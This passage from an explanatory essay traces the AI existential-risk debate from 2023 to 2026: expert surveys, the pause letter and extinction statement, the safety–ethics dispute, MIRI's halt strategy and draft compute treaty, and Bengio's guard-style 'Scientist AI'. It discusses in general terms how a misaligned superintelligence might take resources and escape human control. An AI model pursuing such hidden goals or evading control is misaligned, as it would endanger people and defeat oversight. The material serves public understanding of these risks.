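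Concern about AI risk has also spread further than knowledge of the arguments behind it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wrote to 1,090 AI experts and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10 per cent. Of the respondents, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two claims on which Bostrom built his case in 2014.

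More recent surveys show greater alarm, but they are weaker evidence about AI researchers in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, an amount that a single hurricane can cause.

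In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, though almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which seems to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the 40 per cent figure could be off by nine or ten points either way.

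Researchers' publications are better evidence of their priorities than their survey answers. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics, at 6.0 per cent. Most of the rise came after 2023, years after researchers had started saying in surveys that safety deserved more attention. Money, jobs and the arrival of models worth studying probably contributed more to the rise than a change in researchers' views.

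The size of the AI safety field depends on the definition of safety. Silva counted only work on highly capable systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a much wider definition in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, a familiar engineering problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that people who equate safety with existential risk will drive away engineers who work on such problems. Their review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, so it makes the field look more conventional than it is.

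In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They argue that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge one another's research. Under their definition, Silva's safety and ethics papers would all count as AI safety and make up about 12 per cent of the 2025 total.

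Silva's count also shows that little of the new work concerns the dangers the nonprofits talk about most. Nearly three-quarters of the 2,182 safety papers are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Only 11 are mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, which the company policies depend on. Companies and groups such as METR usually publish those tests themselves, without conference review.

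## 2023: the public letters and the dispute with AI ethics researchers

Until 2023 these arguments took place mostly among researchers, donors and companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people tried it. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. By the end of May two nonprofits had published statements aimed at the general public. Governments paid attention to the statements, and some AI ethics researchers criticized both.

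### The call for a six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. Companies could keep selling their existing systems and continue most other AI research. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and liability for harm that AI causes.

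The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). To hold the companies to their own statements, the staff cited the Asilomar principles, which several company leaders had helped to approve. They also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of computing used for new models, and wrote that they agreed and that this point had come.

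The drafters also listed near and distant dangers together, from propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace people. The list gave people with different worries a reason to sign, though readers who found one of the dangers absurd could dismiss the whole letter because of it.

The institute counts 31,810 signatures, including those of Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) noted that few came from the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter. Some early signatures were forged, because somebody had shared the letter online before the institute was ready. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions false entries for Yann LeCun and the Chinese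 president, Xi Jinping.

The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It proposed to define "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computing used in training. It also admitted that the new rules, which the pause was meant to allow time for, would take longer than six months to agree. The pause made more sense as a way to get competing companies to negotiate, since each might stop if it knew that the others would.

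None of the leading laboratories paused. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. The letter did start a large public debate, which MIRI took as a sign that ordinary people and politicians might listen. The institute reported that UNESCO had used the letter to urge governments to adopt its own principles on AI ethics.

### A sentence of 22 words

The Center for AI Safety, which published the second statement, was barely a year old. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang started it in San Francisco in 2022, around the time Hendrycks finished his doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. According to the Center's *About us*, they founded it because AI was developing quickly, hardly anyone worked on its safety, and society was "ill-prepared to manage the risks". The Center does its own research and lends computing power to about 20 other research groups, since academics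 can rarely afford to experiment on large models.

Hendrycks worried most about competition. In Time's *Dan Hendrycks*, he predicts an 80 per cent chance that an international AI arms race would end in a catastrophe that kills most or all of humanity. His newsletter had warned that Musk's new company would make the race worse. He then became safety adviser to the company, xAI, for $1 a year and no shares, reasoning that it would be powerful with or without him. OpenAI's founders and Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly.

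On 30 May 2023 the Center released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and what to do about them, and that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant, according to its preamble, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A researcher who is privately afraid may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would laugh. If hundreds of them sign a public list, she learns that they share her fear, and they learn that she knows. Hendrycks said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers".

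More than 350 people had signed the statement by the first day, and the number later reached about 600. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of the three leading laboratories, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. After what happened in March, the Center confirmed each signature by email or in person. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did LeCun, who ran its AI research.

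Altman and the others could sign the statement because it required nothing of them. They could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and keep training larger models. The March letter had asked for a sacrifice and got few signatures from the laboratories. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI complained that a statement worded like this was bound to cause alarm and that the signatories should explain what they feared. The criticism was fair, but a more specific statement would have lost some of the signatures that drew press coverage.

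The Center said in its LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that it hoped to make the subject more acceptable to discuss, and this happened quickly. The campaigners Barten and Meindertsma noted soon afterwards that the UN secretary-general had echoed the warning and that Britain's prime minister was spending £100 million on AI safety research. But the British government had announced that money in April, so the statement cannot have caused it. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that officials had discussed extinction in the White House and Downing Street by November, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

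Joep Meindertsma, a 31-year-old in Utrecht, wanted people to do more than sign open letters. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold in May 2023 because he could no longer ignore the existential risk from AI. In *Safety First*, he says he cried every other day and each goodbye to his parents felt as if it could be the last. He founded PauseAI to stop the development of the most powerful systems until someone could prove them safe and keep them under democratic control. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

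The March letter inspired PauseAI's name, and the Future of Life Institute is now the group's largest single funder, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The director of PauseAI's American sister organisation expelled two members who wanted to break the law, and they founded Stop AI. In April 2026, after someone tried to firebomb Altman's house, reporters found that the suspect had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. One critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, argued that people who keep predicting extinction should expect a few anxious followers to turn to extreme action. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it was wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of protest groups.

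### The ethics researchers reply

The first source in the March letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that language models string together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and that larger models use more energy and absorb more prejudice from their training data. The institute cited the paper to support a sentence about "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase the four researchers thought misleading.

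They replied on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded in 2021. They agree with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but call the rest fearmongering and hype (DAIR, 2023). They trace it to *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now. They consider this a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI is already doing.

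The ethics researchers complained that hype about "powerful digital minds" makes people trust chatbots too much. The Future of Life Institute replied that current systems were already competitive with people at many tasks, though it conceded that it might be wrong about AGI. It added that even people who considered AGI hype had reason to worry, because researchers had shown that a program for finding medicines could design new chemical weapons instead. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, so the charge of hype is now much less convincing as a claim about what AI can do. The warning about trusting chatbots has held up better, and it applies just as much to capable systems.

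Gebru and her colleagues also listed harms they said the letter did not address: exploited workers, data taken without permission, large amounts of synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and power concentrated in a few companies. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The institute replied that these harms were "deeply concerning" and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them. The Center for AI Safety also called it "crucial" to address the harm people were already suffering.

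The critics overstated their case, since the letter does mention propaganda, lost jobs and unelected technology leaders. But it doesn't mention discrimination or the low-paid workers who label data. Its main demand would also not have helped people whom existing systems were harming, because GPT-4 and weaker systems would have stayed in use.

The third complaint was that describing AI as a mind that nobody can control excuses its makers from responsibility. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the four wrote. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce, and gig workers, artists and immigrants under automated surveillance to have a say. This objection is weak against the March letter, whose signatories asked for legal liability and independent audits, but better against the May statement, which lists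 extinction as a risk "from AI" next to pandemics and mentions no company. AIwire (2023) reported that Bender called the May list of signatories a "wall of shame".

Some researchers had already tried to connect the two sets of concerns. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the March letter also cites, argues that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely. If automated propaganda destroys trust in health authorities, for example, a country will cope worse with the next pandemic. This argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to fight misinformation, but less reason to care about harms that don't threaten civilisation, such as a biased hiring program.

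### Older grievances

Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team with Mitchell. In late 2020 Google asked her to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or take her name off it. She set conditions for staying. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. When Hinton resigned in 2023 and newspapers treated his warnings as historic, Gebru's supporters asked why he had not spoken up for her. Campos and Schiff count this episode among those that hardened the dispute. They add that Gebru had herself hoped to start a "Slow AI" movement in 2022, a year before she attacked the call for a pause.

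A group that included Luke Thorburn of King's College London collected each side's complaints in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). They withheld some of their references because the subject was so sensitive. Ethics researchers complained that the safety community had more money, recruited students more effectively and placed sympathetic people in government. Companies had fired some ethics researchers for raising concerns, then invested heavily in alignment. Ethics researchers also suspected that rich people fear extinction because it is the only AI disaster that would affect them too.

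Safety researchers complained of mockery. Critics called language models "spicy autocorrect" and compared fear of AI to a religion, without explaining why an uncontrollable system was impossible. Some safety researchers thought working only on bias was like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Differences in manners worsened the dispute. Safety researchers at ethics conferences asked people directly why they dismissed the risk, as they would have asked one another, and those people felt interrogated.

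Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also argued that the safety community follows a single ideology, which they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say that these movements share members, donors and a dream of replacing humanity with something better, and that they inherit much from eugenics. Many safety researchers think the label lumps together quite different ideas.

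The history of the first institutes gives the charge some support. Nick Bostrom was a transhumanist, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity before he came to fear it, and a few donors paid for much of what followed. The racist email that Bostrom published in January 2023 also made the link with eugenics easier to believe. But Hinton, Bengio and Russell came to the subject from computer science, and the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true.

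Thorburn and his co-authors think the main disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Two people who care equally about biased software will still want to spend public money very differently if one puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 per cent and the other puts it at one in a million. Each may then suspect the other of bad motives because, given their own estimate of the risk, the other's priorities look indefensible.

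### Allies in the wrong place

Campos and Schiff find it odd that the safety groups allied with the companies whose products they feared and largely failed to ally with ethics researchers, who also wanted independent audits, privacy and limits on corporate power. In a borrowed comparison, they liken the groups to environmental campaigners who are close friends with oil executives. The alliances with companies got the May statement its most famous signatures, but may also have made the groups reluctant to fund anything the companies would regard as hostile.

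The argument fits the May statement better than the March letter. In March the Future of Life Institute asked for something the companies didn't want, and Gebru and her colleagues still attacked the letter, so distance from industry was not enough to win them over. They objected to the institute's beliefs about the future as well as to its allies, and the two were hard to separate because Musk's foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021. An alliance would have required the ethics researchers to work with people whose central fear they considered a fantasy, and that was probably a bigger obstacle than the companies were.

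### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics from Gebru to the editors of *Nature* have argued that the fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument. Talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
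3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

If it has these effects, the argument concludes, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the first effect. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and could also have caused the fear of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present problems. On the second effect, they point out that many academics and campaigners signed the May statement alongside the executives. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. Finding no evidence for these effects also doesn't show that they don't occur.

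The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms and how serious those would be.

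| What participants rated after reading about extinction | Experiment | Change against the control group | Does it survive correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not (*p* = 0.051) |
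| The same | Third | +0.11 | No |

In the first experiment, people exposed to talk of extinction gave higher ratings to AI's capability to cause immediate harm, whereas distraction should have lowered them. The only sign of distraction appeared in the second experiment and did not reappear in the third, which had more participants. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

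This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and it doesn't cover legislators, donors and editors, who are the critics' main worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding and regulation. Nobody has yet tested those effects nearly as well.

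### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45 per cent used only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and 9.5 per cent both. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

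Roytburg and Miller's method produces some of this figure automatically, because it classifies authors by the papers they have written. Two people who write two safety papers together, and nothing else, both count as safety researchers, so their partnership has to count as one within the camp. One of their comparisons shuffles the labels at random, which removes this link between co-authors' labels and so makes the real network look more divided. A comparison with two other neighbouring specialities, such as translation and speech recognition, would be better, but they did not make one.

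Their other results suggest a smaller gap. Of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two camps, compared with 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration would therefore exist without any divide, although Roytburg and Miller take it as a sign that the connection is fragile. Chains of at most five steps between co-authors connect 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each camp, compared with 21.5 per cent by chance.

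The two communities are therefore separate, but less so than the headline figure implies. The study also leaves out preprints and online forums, so ethics researchers and the people most worried about extinction could be further apart than these numbers suggest.

### Attempts to close the gap

Seth Baum had proposed in 2018 that the two sides unite against AI researchers who ignored the consequences of their work. Two years later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the problem, because they combine several separate questions. Campos and Schiff list four:

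| Question | One possible focus | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI systems? | Those in use today | Much more capable ones |
| Which effects? | Those people already feel | Those that may come later |
| How certain? | Well-documented harms | Speculative ones |
| How large? | Harms of every size | Only extreme ones |

A researcher who asks whether today's recommendation algorithms could slowly destroy democracy is studying a present technology whose effect would be extreme but is uncertain and in the future. She belongs to neither camp and could work with both. Dividing the subject this way should help people who have misunderstood each other, but it would help Gebru and Yudkowsky less, because they understand each other's positions well enough and reject them.

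Other proposals look for joint work without trying to settle the disagreement. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the two camps study which policies would serve them both, and that they defend public debate against manipulation by AI. Roytburg and Miller want to find bias with the methods safety researchers use to look inside models, and want tests that a model passes only if it both resists misuse and treats groups of people fairly. Thorburn and his co-authors report that some ethics researchers first want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the danger is real. Admitting this would do little to weaken the safety researchers' case, since a warning can be true even if it benefits companies.

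Some cooperation followed. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, jointly called for three US policies to address both present and future harms. In 2026 some ethics advocates signed a declaration with people from the safety side.

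## 2023–2026: from technical research to calls for a halt

The public response to the letters of 2023 persuaded MIRI, the oldest AI safety organisation, to change its work. In a January 2024 update, it put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it had done for most of two decades (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI to build a superintelligence, but it now wanted governments to stop anyone from building one until people understood how to do so safely.

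MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two kinds of reasons. The first was that research was going badly. MIRI's staff had admitted in 2020 that the programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". They spent the next two years looking for a better plan without finding one. They also thought most researchers elsewhere were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, though one person expected it to take 52 years.

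People outside the field also listened. In 2000 Yudkowsky had hoped that politicians would ignore the subject, but in March 2023 he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

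Bourgon wrote that the new strategy of policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan seemed even less likely to. This is a reasonable way to choose between bad options, but it depends heavily on how hopeless one thinks alignment research is. Someone who gives the research a one in three chance of success would need a much stronger reason to abandon it than a senator's question.

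Lisa Thiergart, who led MIRI's new technical governance team, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI was still best at research. She wanted it to work on safety standards and to address regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at the laboratories, and she thought giving them technical evidence mattered more than giving the public philosophical arguments. She also doubted that much regulation would pass within one to three years. Nearly three years later no government had agreed to a halt, so she was right about the short term. Laboratory staff have since proved easier to persuade than most legislators, which also supports her view.

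Some readers thought MIRI had given up too early. One guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them started from similar ideas, so their failure proved little. Another worried that if alignment research made progress, or seemed to, nobody would believe MIRI's other warnings. A MIRI employee replied that people *should* trust it less if it was wrong about how hard alignment was.

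Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, are more pessimistic than some of their colleagues. They think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first make people smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. A halt long enough for that could last decades.

### A deliberately blunt message

A few months after the update, MIRI (2024) explained how it would talk to the public. It said it wanted the most powerful governments to end the development of frontier AI worldwide "before it is too late". Until governments were ready to do that, it asked them and the laboratories to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, chip controls and procedures needed to stop AI development quickly.

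Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, save up credibility and ask only for what politicians already considered reasonable. She rejected this advice because many other groups were already taking that approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also thought that audiences were tired of politicians' usual manoeuvring and would notice if MIRI tried to manipulate them, and that nobody would take action as drastic as MIRI wanted without hearing the full argument for it.

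MIRI also refused to accept a weaker law in exchange for wider support. Politicians usually make such compromises, and they often work well, since half a railway budget still builds some railway. But a law that stops half of the superintelligence projects achieves very little if any superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone.

One objection is that officials will stop inviting people who talk this way, and MIRI conceded that this might happen for a while. The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that partial agreements can be useful. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests, but governments built later treaties on it. MIRI's approach was the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's in its mild 2015 open letter. MIRI did not expect to win over most AI experts or think it had to.

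The organization left protests to other groups, although some of its staff attended them. It didn't build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it thought the worst ones couldn't be demonstrated until it was too late. It also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky.

### The book and the money

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI system rather than design it. Engineers write the training program, but the training sets billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so nobody can look up a model's goals or write in better ones. A model may behave well in training and still have goals its developers didn't intend, and a superintelligence with such goals would have both the reason and the ability to take the resources people need. The premises are similar to Bostrom's in 2014, but the conclusion,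 which the title states, is more confident than his.

MIRI (2025) reports that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that journalists either called it essential or dismissed it. Its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired general, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, which suggests that support for blunt warnings about AI was not limited to one political party. Some members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI didn't name them and acknowledged that it was too early to know whether they would act.

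The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It wanted enough in reserve to cover two years of spending at about $8 million a year, and it expected to have $10 million, so it asked for $6 million. It raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Two large gifts then more than closed the gap. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, gave $10 million. Moskovitz provided about three-fifths of the money MIRI raised that winter. About 350 people donated to the fundraiser, and more than half of them were new donors. So the new strategy attracted supporters, but MIRI still depended on a few rich people.

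MIRI's *Announcing* describes AI StopWatch, a daily news service that MIRI's writers were publishing by the summer of 2026. The service covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. The writers hope that people who come for the other subjects will also read about extinction.

### A draft treaty

MIRI published a first draft of a treaty along with the book, and its governance team then wrote a longer version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

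The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted. The team estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two freely available models from 2025, took four to five times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as software for self-driving cars.

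To enforce this, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption and informers, and inspectors would watch how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building. If a country kept building superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means" to disrupt the project. Yudkowsky had been more explicit in his *TIME* article, saying that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

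The ban on some research is the most unusual part, and the team says it would rather not need one. Better methods reduce the number of operations a developer needs for a given level of ability. The team assumes that this number falls by a factor of three every year, so a model that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/3ᵗ after *t* years. Developers could then get from 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴ after

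*t* = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

In a little over four years, then, training that nobody has to report could produce a model that the treaty would forbid today. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to watch home computers, which the team considers undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single discovery could make the limits outdated sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore ban research on more capable general AI. The team believes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and that inspectors could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

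The restrictions would end when alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years and broadly agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their plan does not exist, that a government might run a secret project, and that leaders who suspected one might break the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. They also describe how governments could reach the treaty in stages, starting with measures that build trust, because arms control has usually worked that way. This staged approach is more flexible than MIRI's communications strategy, which presents compromise mainly as a danger.

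### What a halt would cost

A halt would delay the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent half of these deaths, a 20-year halt would lead to 600 million deaths that could have been prevented, equal to 7.5 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Someone who cares only about people alive today should support the halt only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. The treaty proposal gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction as an example of an unacceptable risk, and the halt would have to remove more than three-quarters of that risk to meet this threshold.

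The figure for medicine is on the high side, because even an excellent drug takes years to test and many of those who die are already very old. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would justify almost any delay that prevented extinction. But it shows why two people who take the risk seriously can disagree about a long halt. One may think the risk is 2 per cent, or that a halt would remove little of it.

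A halt might remove little of the risk if researchers need better AI to solve alignment. Anthropic and other companies hope that AI systems will soon do much of the alignment research. If they're right, a ban on stronger models would also ban the best tool for making them safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to trust the systems' answers before they knew how to make trustworthy systems. These are good reasons to doubt the companies' plan, but they don't show that human researchers would do better during a halt. If MIRI is right about its own record, 20 more years of the same work might also fail.

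Critics also fear that a state enforcing the treaty by tracking chips and questioning researchers about their work could use the same powers against its opponents. The treaty's drafters admit this risk but think the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence and between one and ten people to control it.

Others would rather wait until AI is visibly dangerous and pause then. The paper argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that a treaty would have to be much stricter once a dangerous model existed, because it would have to control which models people ran as well as which they trained. Every year of delay also means more chips to find. These are good arguments for preparing early, but people can accept them without wanting a halt now, as many at the AI companies did in 2026.

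### Other ways to slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In 2023 the institute had asked for a fixed period, but this time it set conditions instead. These make the demand easier to defend, since few people want to build something that scientists think is unsafe and the public opposes. But the signatories did not say how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support, and both sides could argue about that for years.

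The AI Futures Project tried to describe what should happen after a halt begins. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or rule by a few people. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call "Plan A", the scenario in *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The great powers also accept that each could destroy the other's AI computers, much as each can already destroy the other's cities.

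Plan A puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at between 10 and 30 per cent, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026). But it predicts enormous economic growth during the delay. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people who want the abundance have to avoid the risks first. Semafor's columnist thought this argument might persuade more people than fear had. He also pointed out that today's AI could support years of growth even if developers stopped improving it. This weakens the objection that a halt would sacrifice AI's benefits, though a halt would still delay any benefits that require better AI.

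The columnist also compared the plan to a fairy tale, because world leaders suddenly put aside their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the Americans in the story make only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally. The scenario therefore can't show whether the plan would survive an ordinary American government. Karnofsky's old complaint about MIRI, that its scenario depended on too many specific conditions, applies here too. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) responds to this kind of worry by asking others to write rival scenarios. It argues that vague plans can hide contradictions that a detailed one exposes.

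| Proposal | What developers would have to stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research on more capable general AI | Reliable alignment methods, perhaps after decades |
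| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Frontier development for a couple of years, then superintelligence | 2040 |

Yoshua Bengio supported the calls for a ban but continued to work on a technical solution. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Its researchers want to build what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI system's planned action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was too high.

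This is close to the "tool" that Karnofsky recommended in 2012, and the old objections to it still apply. Companies may prefer agents without a guard because a guard slows them down, and the guard's estimates have to be right even in unfamiliar situations. But LawZero's work would be useful with or without a halt. It could help meet the conditions for lifting a halt, and companies might adopt the guard even if governments never agree to one.

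### The laboratories' staff ask for a brake

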